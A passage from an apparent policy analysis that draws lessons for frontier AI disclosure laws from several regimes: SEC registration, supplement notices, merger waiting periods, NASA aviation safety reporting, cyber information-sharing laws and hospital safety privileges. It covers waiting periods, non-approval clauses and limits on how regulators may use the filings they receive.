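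Wang and colleagues found only 23 such filings over 34 days of the 2018–19 shutdown, and knew of none that had taken effect. That is about 0.7 a day, compared with 3.6 a day in 2025. Sections 8 and 23 were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the difference. The staff's position had changed, and Lynn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Registration Statements*, singles out the new guidance on pricing as the surprise of the 2025 shutdown. But the earlier shutdown also came over Christmas and after a sharp fall in share prices, so it is hard to say how much the staff's help contributed to the increase.

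More companies went ahead, as the inequality in the theory section predicts. A shutdown lengthens the wait (*d*) by an unknown amount, and the chairman's endorsement lowered the chance of an order (*p*). But the companies had the agency's encouragement, so the episode is weak evidence of how many would have gone ahead against its wishes.

Stock exchange policies kept the other companies waiting. Nasdaq's policy for the shutdown, which Dunshee reproduces, was generally not to list a newly public company unless it had substantially completed the SEC's comment process. The New York Stock Exchange had published a similar policy in 2019. A company that had received no SEC comments could therefore gain the legal right to sell its shares but have no major exchange on which to trade them. In late October, Davis Polk knew of no team comfortable launching an IPO without any SEC review, and was unsure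 whether auditors would consent to one.

Section 23 forbids sellers from telling buyers that the SEC has approved a security, but it doesn't stop an exchange from making the SEC's review a condition of listing. A non-approval clause in an AI law would have the same gap if it covered only what developers say to customers. Cloud providers, insurers and public purchasers could still require evidence that an agency had finished reviewing a filing.

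When the staff returned on 13 November, they faced more than 900 new registration statements. They let companies already on the 20-day route finish it. A company that wanted to go faster could ask for acceleration, but only if it first restored the delaying amendment, giving up its right to proceed without the staff.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed revising Rule 473. The law firm SRFC (2026) explains that most registration statements would then count as delayed unless the company added a sentence choosing the 20-day route. The change would mainly save companies from copying out a standard paragraph, but it would also reverse the default Congress set, under which registration statements take effect unless delayed.

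### Did the staff start to judge merit?

Companies wait for the SEC's staff to review their filings, but the staff have mostly limited that review to disclosure. The SEC states that its staff do not evaluate the merits of a transaction or decide whether an investment suits anyone. Companies with no profits and poor prospects regularly go public, as long as they describe those prospects honestly.

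The clearest exception involved acceleration. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle planned to go public with a rule requiring its investors to arbitrate disputes instead of suing. No SEC rule prohibited this, but the staff told Carlyle that they did not expect to accelerate its registration statement, and Carlyle dropped the plan. American companies generally avoided such terms until September 2025, when the Commission announced that the terms would no longer affect its decisions on acceleration.

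The staff could do this because section 8 limits stop orders much more tightly than acceleration. A stop order requires a defect in the disclosure, but in deciding whether to accelerate, the SEC must consider "the public interest and the protection of investors", which could cover almost any term that officials dislike. An AI law could have the same flaw if it restricted the grounds for blocking a model but let officials grant early access, faster review or a place on a list of trusted developers for any reason they liked.

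State officials continued to judge the merit of securities offerings long after 1933. In 1980, Massachusetts regulators barred the public from buying shares in Apple's IPO because they thought the price was too high for the company's earnings. Congress ended most of this review with the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, 2026) explains that states may no longer require registration or qualification of securities listed on a national exchange, although they can still prosecute fraud. The 1996 Act also bars states from directly or indirectly restricting such offerings "based on the merits".

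That limit has held for thirty years, and the SEC now wants to extend it. Venable's *SEC Proposes Registered Offering Reform* (2026) describes the proposal as part of the agency's "Make IPOs Great Again" agenda. The proposal would override state registration for all offerings registered with the SEC, including those of unlisted property funds. The SEC expects lower costs and faster sales. AFREF (2026), a coalition of consumer, labour and civil-rights groups, objects that unlisted offerings would lose state review while other proposals reduce what companies disclose. Its concern has some force, because unlisted funds don't have to meet an exchange's listing standards either.

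The 1996 Act was more effective than section 23 because it removed state officials' power to withhold permission, whereas section 23 only describes what federal permission does not mean. But the Act also made listing on an exchange the way to avoid state review, which increased the power of the exchanges that insisted on SEC comments in 2025.

### Supplements: a notice with little behind it

The FDA has much less to offer or withhold under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which covers vitamins, herbs and similar products. An ingredient first sold in the United States after 15 October 1994 counts as new, and a company must usually send the FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before selling a supplement that contains it. The main exception is for ingredients already present in the food supply in the same chemical form.

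The company may start selling 75 days after it notifies the FDA. Under an FDA regulation, the agency's failure to respond is not a finding that the ingredient is safe. To remove a product from the market later, the government has to prove in court that the product is unsafe or otherwise violates the law, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency. By contrast, companies could once proceed with a new industrial chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act during a notice period, but in 2016 Congress required the agency to make a finding first.

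This procedure has nothing like acceleration. The FDA does not declare a notice effective, and a supplement maker does not need to set its price on a particular evening. As the theory predicts, a company facing an agency with so few other powers has little reason to wait longer than the law requires.

Many companies apparently do not file even the notice. In 2016 the FDA estimated that about 5,560 new supplement products reached the market each year, but it had received fewer than 1,000 notifications in more than two decades. These figures cannot be used to calculate a violation rate, because most new products contain only old ingredients and no authoritative list of old ingredients exists. Companies can also avoid the notice by deciding for themselves that an ingredient is generally recognised as safe and selling it first in ordinary food. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest widespread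 avoidance.

A company that does file gets little protection from the FDA's silence, or even from a favourable reply. In 2022 the agency acknowledged a manufacturer's notice for NMN, an ingredient sold as an anti-ageing product, without raising any objection. Later that year it decided in a letter that NMN could not be a supplement, because a drug company had started to study it first. Amazon then told sellers to stop listing NMN, which gave the letter much of the effect of a ban although no court had ruled on it. The FDA reversed itself again in September 2025. The non-approval rule worked as written, since it left the agency free to change its mind, but the company was no better off for having filed.

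### What buyers make of the disclaimer

The 1994 law lets a company claim without FDA approval that a supplement supports some function of the body, such as healthy joints. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. This non-approval clause is addressed to ordinary shoppers, and researchers have tested whether shoppers understand it.

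Disclaimers on dietary supplements mostly fail to inform consumers as intended. A Harris poll in 2002, eight years after the law passed, found that 59 percent of American adults believed a government agency had to approve supplements before sale. *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* (Dodge and Kaufman, 2007) found that the disclaimer did not change how safe or effective people thought a product was. *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the research and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

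The wording may be partly to blame. The disclaimer covers only a claim about the body, so a shopper could understand it and still assume that the FDA had checked the pills for safety. A notice on an AI product that an agency "has not evaluated this report" would leave room for the same mistake. A clearer notice would say that no agency has tested the model or decided whether it is safe. Business customers with lawyers may need the reminder less, but many AI users are more like supplement shoppers than investment banks.

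### The price in safety

Critics of the 1994 law think it has protected companies too well. Their main example is ephedra, a herbal stimulant in weight-loss products that doctors linked to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997 but had to withdraw much of the proposal after criticism of its evidence. Meanwhile, one manufacturer, Metabolife, had collected more than 14,000 complaints about health effects without passing them on. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, a year after a professional baseball player who had taken one died. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

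The 75-day notice would not have prevented this, because ephedra was already on sale in 1994. The delay came from the burden of proof and the lack of any duty to report injuries. Congress added a reporting duty in 2006, requiring companies to report serious adverse events within 15 business days, but left the burden of proof unchanged. The scandal thus led to more disclosure but not to an approval requirement, which counts against the view that accidents remove every limit on an agency.

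OxyElite Pro, another weight-loss product, is a better test of the notice requirement. Its maker had not notified the FDA about aegeline, a new ingredient it contained. By early 2014, health officials had linked the product to 97 illnesses, including 47 hospitalizations, three liver transplants and one death. A review before sale might have caught the danger, but enforcing the existing notice requirement might have caught it too.

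The total harm is harder to judge. *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller et al., 2015) estimates from the records of 63 hospitals that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States. About a fifth involved children who had taken them unsupervised, and many older patients had choked on a pill. Requiring approval of ingredients would have prevented few of those cases. It could have done more about weight-loss and energy products, which caused many of the heart problems among younger adults. Forgoing approval could turn out much worse for frontier AI, because a single failure might do more damage than years of bad supplements.

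The FDA does not have a complete list of the supplements on sale. Senator Dick Durbin has repeatedly introduced bills that would require companies to register their products and labels. The 2022 version, which Durbin sponsored with the Republican Mike Braun, came closest to becoming law. A Senate committee included mandatory listing in a larger FDA bill that June, but Congress left it out of the law it passed in September. Durbin tried again in 2024 but failed.

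The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry trade group, supports a listing requirement, while the Natural Products Association has fought it as a step towards approval before sale. That fear has some basis, given what happened to the 20-day period in securities law. But the SEC's staff gained power over companies through acceleration and pricing, and a listing law need not give the FDA similar powers. Congress could make a listing take effect on receipt and give the agency no power to reject it. Retailers would be harder to control. If Amazon refused to sell any supplement without a listing number, a company would need that number to reach much of its market, just as some Chinese developers need one to get into an app store.

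## Filing records: merger notification

Merging companies, unlike companies selling new securities, rely on the deadline Congress set. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the law at issue in the 2026 ruling on longer merger forms, they usually close a large deal once the waiting period ends, without any official approving it. But officials extend the wait for roughly one deal in fifty, and when they oppose a deal, the companies usually settle or abandon it before a judge rules.

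### From notice to lawsuit

The buyer and the seller both file with the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which decide between themselves who will handle any deal that needs investigating. Under section 7A of the Clayton Act, the companies must then wait 30 days before closing the deal, or 15 days if the buyer is offering cash directly to shareholders. The agencies can end the waiting period early, and it expires automatically if they take no action.

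Before the 30 days end, the investigating agency may issue a *second request*, a demand for more documents and information. The deal then stays on hold until the companies substantially comply, and normally for another 30 days after that. Only a federal district court can extend the wait. An agency that wants to stop the deal has to sue, usually by asking a judge for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the deal while the case continues.

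The Act limits official delay less than its 30-day periods suggest. The final 30 days begin only when the companies comply with the agency's request for information, and the agency decides how much to ask for. Companies that find a request excessive can petition a senior official who is not responsible for the case, but that official works for the same agency.

Companies that close a merger before the waiting period ends face penalties of up to $53,088 a day. In one recent case, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyer had taken over much of the target's daily business before the period ended. These penalties probably help explain why merging companies file much more reliably than supplement makers seem to.

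### Why Congress added a wait

Before 1976, companies could complete a merger before the government knew about it. Baer (1996), who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, recalled that El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential competitor and kept it for most of the 17 years the government took to undo the purchase. By one estimate, El Paso earned $10 million a year from it. From 1956 to 1971, the government challenged 167 mergers but sought a preliminary injunction against only 50. It eventually won about 90 percent of its merger cases from roughly that period, yet Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90 percent of the cases he studied. By the time the government won, the companies had often combined their staff, factories and trademarks.

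The FTC had already tried notification without a waiting period. It set up its own reporting programme in 1969 but had no authority to make companies delay their deals. Companies could close a deal while FTC staff were still gathering information, and had no reason to answer questions quickly. Baer was defending his bureau's powers when he described this weakness, but the weakness is clear. A filing helps an agency prevent harm only if the agency can act before the harm becomes hard to reverse.

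### How deals end

The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* covers the year to 30 September 2025. Companies reported 2,006 transactions, and the agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them.

| Stage | Transactions | Share of the 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency took the deal for investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

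From 2016 to 2025, the agencies issued 509 second requests for 21,496 eligible transactions, or 2.4 percent. The yearly rate varied little, staying between 1.6 and 3.0 percent.

The agencies took 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, including two over deals that companies did not have to report. They settled five when they announced their objections. Companies abandoned four deals before any lawsuit and restructured another four after officials raised concerns. The other five led to lawsuits, of which two later settled and one, over an arrangement between the property sites Zillow and Redfin, was still awaiting trial when the report came out. Judges ruled on only two of the 18 deals. One blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying a rival maker of heart valves, and another refused to block the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices.

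Other years look similar. In fiscal 2022, 17 of the FTC's 23 merger actions, by its corrected count, ended in a consent order (a binding settlement) or with the companies abandoning or restructuring the deal. The two agencies took 32 actions in fiscal 2024, according to the FTC, but only 18 in 2025. Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026) add in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* that the agencies have become more willing to settle.

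These counts probably miss some of the Act's influence. Companies may not propose mergers that their lawyers expect the agencies to fight, and the agencies themselves judge which abandoned deals to credit to their investigations.

### How delay becomes bargaining power

Before the Act, a merged company benefited from long litigation because it kept the profits of the deal while the case went on. Companies now cannot close a deal while it is being investigated, so delay hurts them. Baer says this is why they cooperate with second requests in a way they rarely do once a merger is complete.

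In a hypothetical example, a merger is worth 100 units to the companies, and they have a 75 percent chance of winning in court. If they could close the deal before going to court, they would give up at most 25 units to settle, their expected loss at trial. If the deal is instead on hold for 12 months of document production and court proceedings, and each month costs them 3 units, fighting is worth 75 − 36 = 39 units, so they would give up as much as 61 to close at once. The delay lets the agency demand more than twice as much, even though its legal case is no stronger.

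Part of the monthly cost of waiting comes from keeping a lender committed and retaining anxious employees and customers, according to research cited by Sokol (2024) in *Antitrust Merger Control as a Regulatory Sandbox*. Collins (2026) reports in *Merger Antitrust Law* that investigations became substantially longer under the Trump and Biden administrations.

The ordinary 30-day wait gives officials much less power. Companies often ask the agencies to end it early, and from fiscal 2016 to 2020 the agencies granted about 77 percent of those requests. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back* recounts that the agencies suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later. In the three full fiscal years between those dates, they granted eight of nearly 3,000 requests. A company that did not receive a second request lost at most a few weeks,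 because the wait still ended by law.

Companies selling securities gave up a similar deadline partly because they needed the SEC's cooperation to price their shares. Merging companies have usually agreed on a price before they file, and they need nothing more from the reviewing agency once the waiting period ends.

### Law enforcement or regulation?

In 1997 the lawyers Joe Sims and Deborah Herman argued in the *Antitrust Law Journal* that the Act had unintentionally turned merger enforcement into a form of regulation. Sims had worked on the bill for the Justice Department in the 1970s and later represented merging companies. In 1979 Latimer had already attacked the 100 pages of filing rules, in *Premerger Notification*, as runaway regulation, and in a 1995 article quoted by Sokol, Douglas Melamed described a shift towards a "Regulatory Model".

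Officials can enforce a second request without going to a judge, because the companies cannot close their deal until they comply. Sims (2002), in *Appraising DOJ's New Initiative for Pre-Merger Review*, compares it with a civil investigative demand, which the Justice Department uses for deals outside the Act. If a company resists such a demand, the department has to ask a court to enforce it, and the deal is not automatically on hold in the meantime. Sims says that officials making second requests therefore ask for far more than they need to judge the deal, partly to collect evidence for a trial that seldom takes place. If few cases reach a judge, the officials' own view of which mergers are legal becomes the rule that companies follow.

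The Act also came to cover far more deals than its sponsors expected. Sims said in an interview with Coniglio (2026), on *Creative Discussion Podcast*, that they had expected perhaps the 150 largest a year. Companies filed for 861 in fiscal 1979 and 3,087 in fiscal 1996. In Sims's account, antitrust lawyers who had mostly been litigators became regulatory lawyers.

Sims wanted companies to be able to appeal to a magistrate against an excessive second request. A bill introduced by Senator Orrin Hatch would have allowed this, but the agencies opposed it, and business groups gave up the appeal in return for a higher filing threshold, which Congress enacted in 2000. That was a sensible trade for a company that merges rarely and may never receive a second request. An AI developer that releases several frontier models a year would have more reason to insist on the right to appeal.

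Defenders of the Act reply that nearly all deals go through untouched and that courts still decide the contested ones. Cary, a senior FTC official in the 1990s, called it a "narrowly tailored law". Rinner (2025), a Justice Department official, made the legal point in *DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon*: "you don't need to ask for permission to do a deal". Sokol accepts that the system is partly regulatory but thinks it has worked very well, because published merger guidelines and early talks with officials let companies predict how the agencies will treat a deal.

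Rinner is right about the law, and the GTCR case shows that the difference between notification and licensing matters in practice. The FTC opposed the purchase, had to prove its case and failed, whereas under a licence GTCR would have had to persuade the FTC. The lawsuit still led the companies to sell part of a coatings business. But Sims and Herman's description fits the deals that officials oppose, since most of those end in a bargain.

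Frontier AI developers would also face more scrutiny than the average rate of second requests suggests. In fiscal 2025, the agencies issued second requests for four of the 542 deals worth less than $300 million and four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion. AI disclosure laws apply to a few very large companies whose products officials already watch closely, so these companies' filings would probably get the kind of attention the agencies give the biggest mergers.

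A bargain can also include terms that a court might not have ordered. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival on condition that the combined company not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC presented this as a safeguard against collusion, a competition concern. Because the companies agreed to the order, the FTC did not have to prove in court that the merger justified it. The same month, Rinner promised that the Justice Department would not use the threat of a merger case to pursue policies beyond the antitrust laws. He also criticised what his superior called "shadow decrees", in which officials tell companies to sell a business and refile, and the public never sees the terms.

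### What an expired wait is worth

The Act's non-approval clause, section 7A(i)(1), mainly protects the government. It provides that an agency's action or failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding or any action with respect to such acquisition". The agencies may therefore let the waiting period expire and still sue years after the companies merge, under the antitrust laws or any other statute.

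For decades, companies had little reason to worry about a challenge after the merger waiting period ended. Paul, Weiss (2021) advised that if the period ended without a second request, companies could be confident of no further action in all but the most unusual situations. Challenges to completed mergers were very rare and generally concerned deals too small to report.

Filings more than doubled, from 1,637 transactions in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021. In August 2021 the FTC (2021) announced that it could not fully investigate every deal in time and had begun sending some companies form letters warning that its investigation remained open and that it might later find the deal unlawful. Companies that went ahead did so "at their own risk". The FTC added that a company that received no letter should not assume its deal was lawful. Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty into the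 HSR Review Process* points out that this technically repeated what the Act already provided.

In the theory section's terms, companies had treated *q*, the chance of an order after waiting, as close to zero, and the letters led them to raise that estimate even though the law had not changed. A company that held back until the FTC closed its file would have been waiting for consent that no statute required. Most companies apparently kept merging, since they reported 3,152 transactions in the next fiscal year, though that total does not measure how many letter recipients hesitated.

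The letters also limit the advantage that a waiting period has over required approval when an agency is short of staff. The companies could still close their deals on time, but they took on legal risk because of the FTC's backlog. OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI would leave the same problem unless the law also restricted what the government could do to a model after its release.

Rinner said in a 2025 speech that the Justice Department would not send such letters, and likened them to a gangster warning that something bad might happen to a nice merger. Kowarski (2025) reports in *Fired DOJ official Rinner urges short US premerger form, praises former colleagues* that Rinner had lost his job by late July. His promise does not bind his successors, and the clause that makes the letters possible is still law.

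The most prominent use of the power to sue late was against Meta, then called Facebook. The company bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and declined to challenge them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. In 2020 the FTC sued to break up the company, arguing that it had made the two purchases to protect a monopoly in social networking.

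Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) reports that Meta won on 18 November 2025. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube and held no monopoly in that wider market. Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, so its delay in suing hurt its case. The earlier reviews had not prevented five years of litigation, and they were not the reason Meta won.

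Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes the judge's opinion as saying that the FTC had "approved" the two purchases. If a federal judge can use that word for a decision not to sue, a non-approval clause is unlikely to stop customers and journalists from using it about an AI model.

A non-approval clause of this kind thus leaves companies with a lasting risk and gives the government a power that becomes harder to use over time. That power is still worth keeping for AI, because a model's dangers may appear only after millions of people have used it. Congress could narrow the clause by letting an agency reopen a filing only on facts that the developer withheld or that emerged after release, which would give the most protection to developers that disclosed the most. Lawyers would argue over which facts were new, but developers would know more about their position than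 Meta did in 2014.

### The parts that AI proposals copy

No major AI proposal combines the Act's waiting period, its power to extend the wait and its requirement that the government sue.

| Part of the Act | Contribution | Nearest counterpart in AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Gives officials time to act before a deal becomes hard to undo, then ends without their consent | OpenAI's evaluation before release, with a statutory deadline |
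| Second request | Gets officials more information, and lets them delay a deal without a judge | The FRONTIER Act's additional assessments (information) and provisional orders (delay) |
| Need to sue | Makes the government start the case and prove it | Anthropic's proposal that the agency persuade a court before stopping a model |

The FRONTIER Act divides the functions of a second request between two tools. An additional assessment gives officials information without delaying a release, and a provisional order stops a model without a lawsuit. The order requires a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a stricter condition than any that applies to a second request.

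The requirement that the government sue to block a merger does the most to keep merger review from becoming a licence, and a similar requirement would do the same for AI. It would also be the hardest part to keep in an emergency, since even a quick injunction takes time. A short emergency order that lapsed unless a judge extended it would be a reasonable compromise.

The case for a waiting period is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The government cannot reliably undo either publication or a completed merger, so the failure of the FTC's 1969 programme is a strong argument for a pause before release. A pause would usually gain the government much less if the developer could still withdraw the model.

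Any power to extend the wait needs a fixed limit, ideally running from the date of the agency's request so that officials cannot prolong the wait by making further requests. In the hypothetical merger, if the total delay were cut from 12 months to 4, the agency could extract at most 37 units instead of 61. A frontier model may have only a few months before a rival overtakes it, so its developer would need a limit of weeks.

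## Court rulings and reporting volumes: confidentiality rules

Companies that report a merger get nearly complete secrecy under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The law exempts their papers from the Freedom of Information Act and lets officials make them public only as part of a legal proceeding. This can include the government's own lawsuit to stop the merger, because the agencies can use the companies' submissions against them.

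"Confidentiality" can mean keeping a filing secret from competitors, journalists and customers, or limiting how the authority that receives it may use it, and a law can do one without the other.

### Why use restrictions matter more

Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on national television in 1987. Congress had compelled his testimony under a statute that bars prosecutors from using such testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government has to prove that its evidence came from an independent source. A jury convicted North of three felonies in 1989, but the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside a year later because prosecutors had not shown that the broadcasts left their witnesses' evidence unaffected. The use restriction protected North even though his testimony was public.

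A developer that delays a release worries about what officials might do, so secrecy does little to change its decision. In the theory section's example, a developer put the chance of an order at 0.2 and waited because its expected loss from releasing (33.6 units) exceeded its loss from waiting (30). Suppose 0.05 of that chance comes from what officials might learn from its filing. Secrecy would leave the chance at 0.2, but an effective restriction on how officials use the filing would cut it to 0.15 and the expected loss to 25.2, so the developer would release.

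Secrecy may help a little, since an agency is under less pressure to react to a report that nobody else has read. But that pressure returns after an accident, when investigators ask what the agency knew. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend giving regulators sensitive details in private. They acknowledge that regulators may still find a company's practices concerning.

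### Aviation reports that bypass the regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's own pilots heard about it.

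The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes those who break its rules, started a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported. Most aviation groups opposed it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study. In April 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

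The system works in four steps.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it on with the name attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators and to the FAA.
3. For any other report, an analyst may phone the sender for more detail. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and removes whatever else could identify the people involved.
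4. NASA warns the FAA and others about hazards and publishes some of the reports. As AOPA, a pilots' association, explains, "ZZZ" stands in for the airport's name.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report made to NASA, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still act on a violation it learns about in another way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers a waiver of penalties in those cases. The agency may record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, have involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and be the person's first found by the FAA in five years. The waiver appears only in guidance, which by its own terms does not have the force of law, so the FAA could withdraw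 it more easily than the regulation.

The FAA tried to end the waiver in 1979. Its head, Langhorne Bond, argued that anonymity was protection enough. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the programme, replied that the FAA had caused much of the problem. In about 28 percent of the blocked cases, it had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report.

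Under a compromise, the waiver would cover only the person who filed a report, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Previously, one report had shielded everyone involved in an incident. The FAA also wrote the use restriction into its regulations, where it remains.

### What the reporting volumes show

NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter of operation, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, while the system's designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* put the figure at 32,000 a year in 1997, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 for 2023, after a dip to 65,656 in 2020. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026.

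These totals are weak evidence of the legal protections' effect. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports. Air traffic has grown, people can now file online, and airlines forward reports from their own programmes.

Changes in the rules are more informative. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses. It revoked the scheme's immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. In 1976 reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over collecting them, although the FAA had already been offering to waive penalties. The main change was who received the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also endorsed the new version, so the change of recipient may not explain the whole rise. But a promise of leniency from the agency that imposes the penalties had evidently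 not been enough to draw out those reports.

The FAA's 2021 circular states that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management. In 1979, Bond's regional directors complained that the reports told them nothing useful that they did not already know. That complaint is hard to reconcile with NASA's later record of more than 8,150 safety alerts and considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against distractions during critical phases of flight.

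An AI law could not copy the anonymity that NASA gives pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that a report about a model would probably identify its developer even with the name removed. The law would have to rely on the use restriction and the choice of recipient instead.

### Three cyber laws

Congress has put use restrictions into three laws that encourage or require companies to tell the government about threats to computer systems and infrastructure.

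| Law | Information covered | Limit on use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Details of infrastructure security that companies volunteer | Without the company's consent, no direct use in civil lawsuits, and no federal use for unrelated purposes | Criminal investigations; information obtained independently |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share | No government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | It may inform cybersecurity regulations; officials may use it against certain serious crimes |
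| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Compulsory reports of major incidents and ransom payments | No government may regulate the company with information obtained solely through its report | It may inform cybersecurity regulations; regulators that accept the report in place of their own; information obtained by subpoena |

The 2002 law's use restriction is weak because it bars only "direct" use in civil cases. An official who reads about a weakness in a company's filing could look for separate evidence of it and sue using that evidence. The aviation rule makes this much harder because it also covers information derived from a report.

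In 2009 a California appeals court exposed another gap in the 2002 law. Santa Clara County had submitted its electronic map of land parcels to the federal government as protected infrastructure information, then refused to release the map to an open-government group. The court ordered the county to release it, reasoning that the federal bar on disclosure applied to governments that received such information from federal officials, not to a county that had submitted its own, so only the federal copy was protected.

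The 2015 law is broader because it binds federal, state, tribal and local governments. It also denies federal agencies any authority under the law to require a company to share threat data as a condition of a contract or grant. This limit matters for de facto licensing because public purchasers can make a voluntary step compulsory in practice.

Officials may not use a company's data to punish that company, but the exception for regulations lets an agency with specific authority over cybersecurity use the same data to write a rule that binds the whole industry. An AI law with this exception would let an agency use filings to add conditions by rule, unless the law also limited the agency's rulemaking.

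Legal protection has not guaranteed that companies share much information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, partly because a major federal participant stopped contributing. Companies still seem to value the protections, which lapse unless Congress renews them. In November 2026, infrastructure operators' associations asked for a ten-year renewal, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

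The 2022 law is the closest model for AI because its reports will be compulsory. A covered company will have to report a major incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The use restriction covers a company that reports. If a company stays silent and the government has to subpoena the facts, officials may pass them to a regulator or prosecutor for use against it. This difference gives companies a reason to report on time.

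Nobody knows yet how well these confidentiality rules work. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final incident reporting rule, sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for the review to finish on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

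### When another law requires the same records

Hospitals have had a similar protection since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Congress wanted doctors and nurses to describe their mistakes candidly, so that others could learn from them. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to an outside body called a patient safety organisation, and the Act makes that analysis privileged. Patients generally cannot obtain it for a lawsuit, and state boards cannot use it to discipline the people who provided the care.

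The Act's privilege does not cover a patient's medical record or information that exists separately from the hospital's safety system. The Act also leaves in place any duty under other laws to keep records. State courts used these limits to narrow the privilege.

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court considered an incident report written after a patient died following spinal surgery. State regulations required hospitals to keep such reports, and the court held that information normally found in them did not become privileged merely because the hospital put it in its federal safety system.

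*Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) went further. Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of "any adverse medical incident". After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, her family sued and asked for the hospital's records of such incidents. The hospital produced some but withheld others as privileged under the federal Act. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover records that Florida law required the hospital to create or maintain, and that the Act did not override the patients' right. Later that year, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

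The Florida court's ruling had a reasonable basis in what the Act says about other record-keeping duties. But if a state requires records of every adverse incident and then lets patients see them, little is left for the federal privilege to protect. Hospital staff who write a candid account have to assume that a plaintiff's lawyer may read it.

Other rulings have been more favorable to hospitals. Kentucky's court softened its position in 2016, indicating that judges need not search a hospital's safety system if the hospital has met its state reporting duties. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Florida held that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes. A Florida hospital's protection may therefore depend partly on whether a case is in state or federal court.

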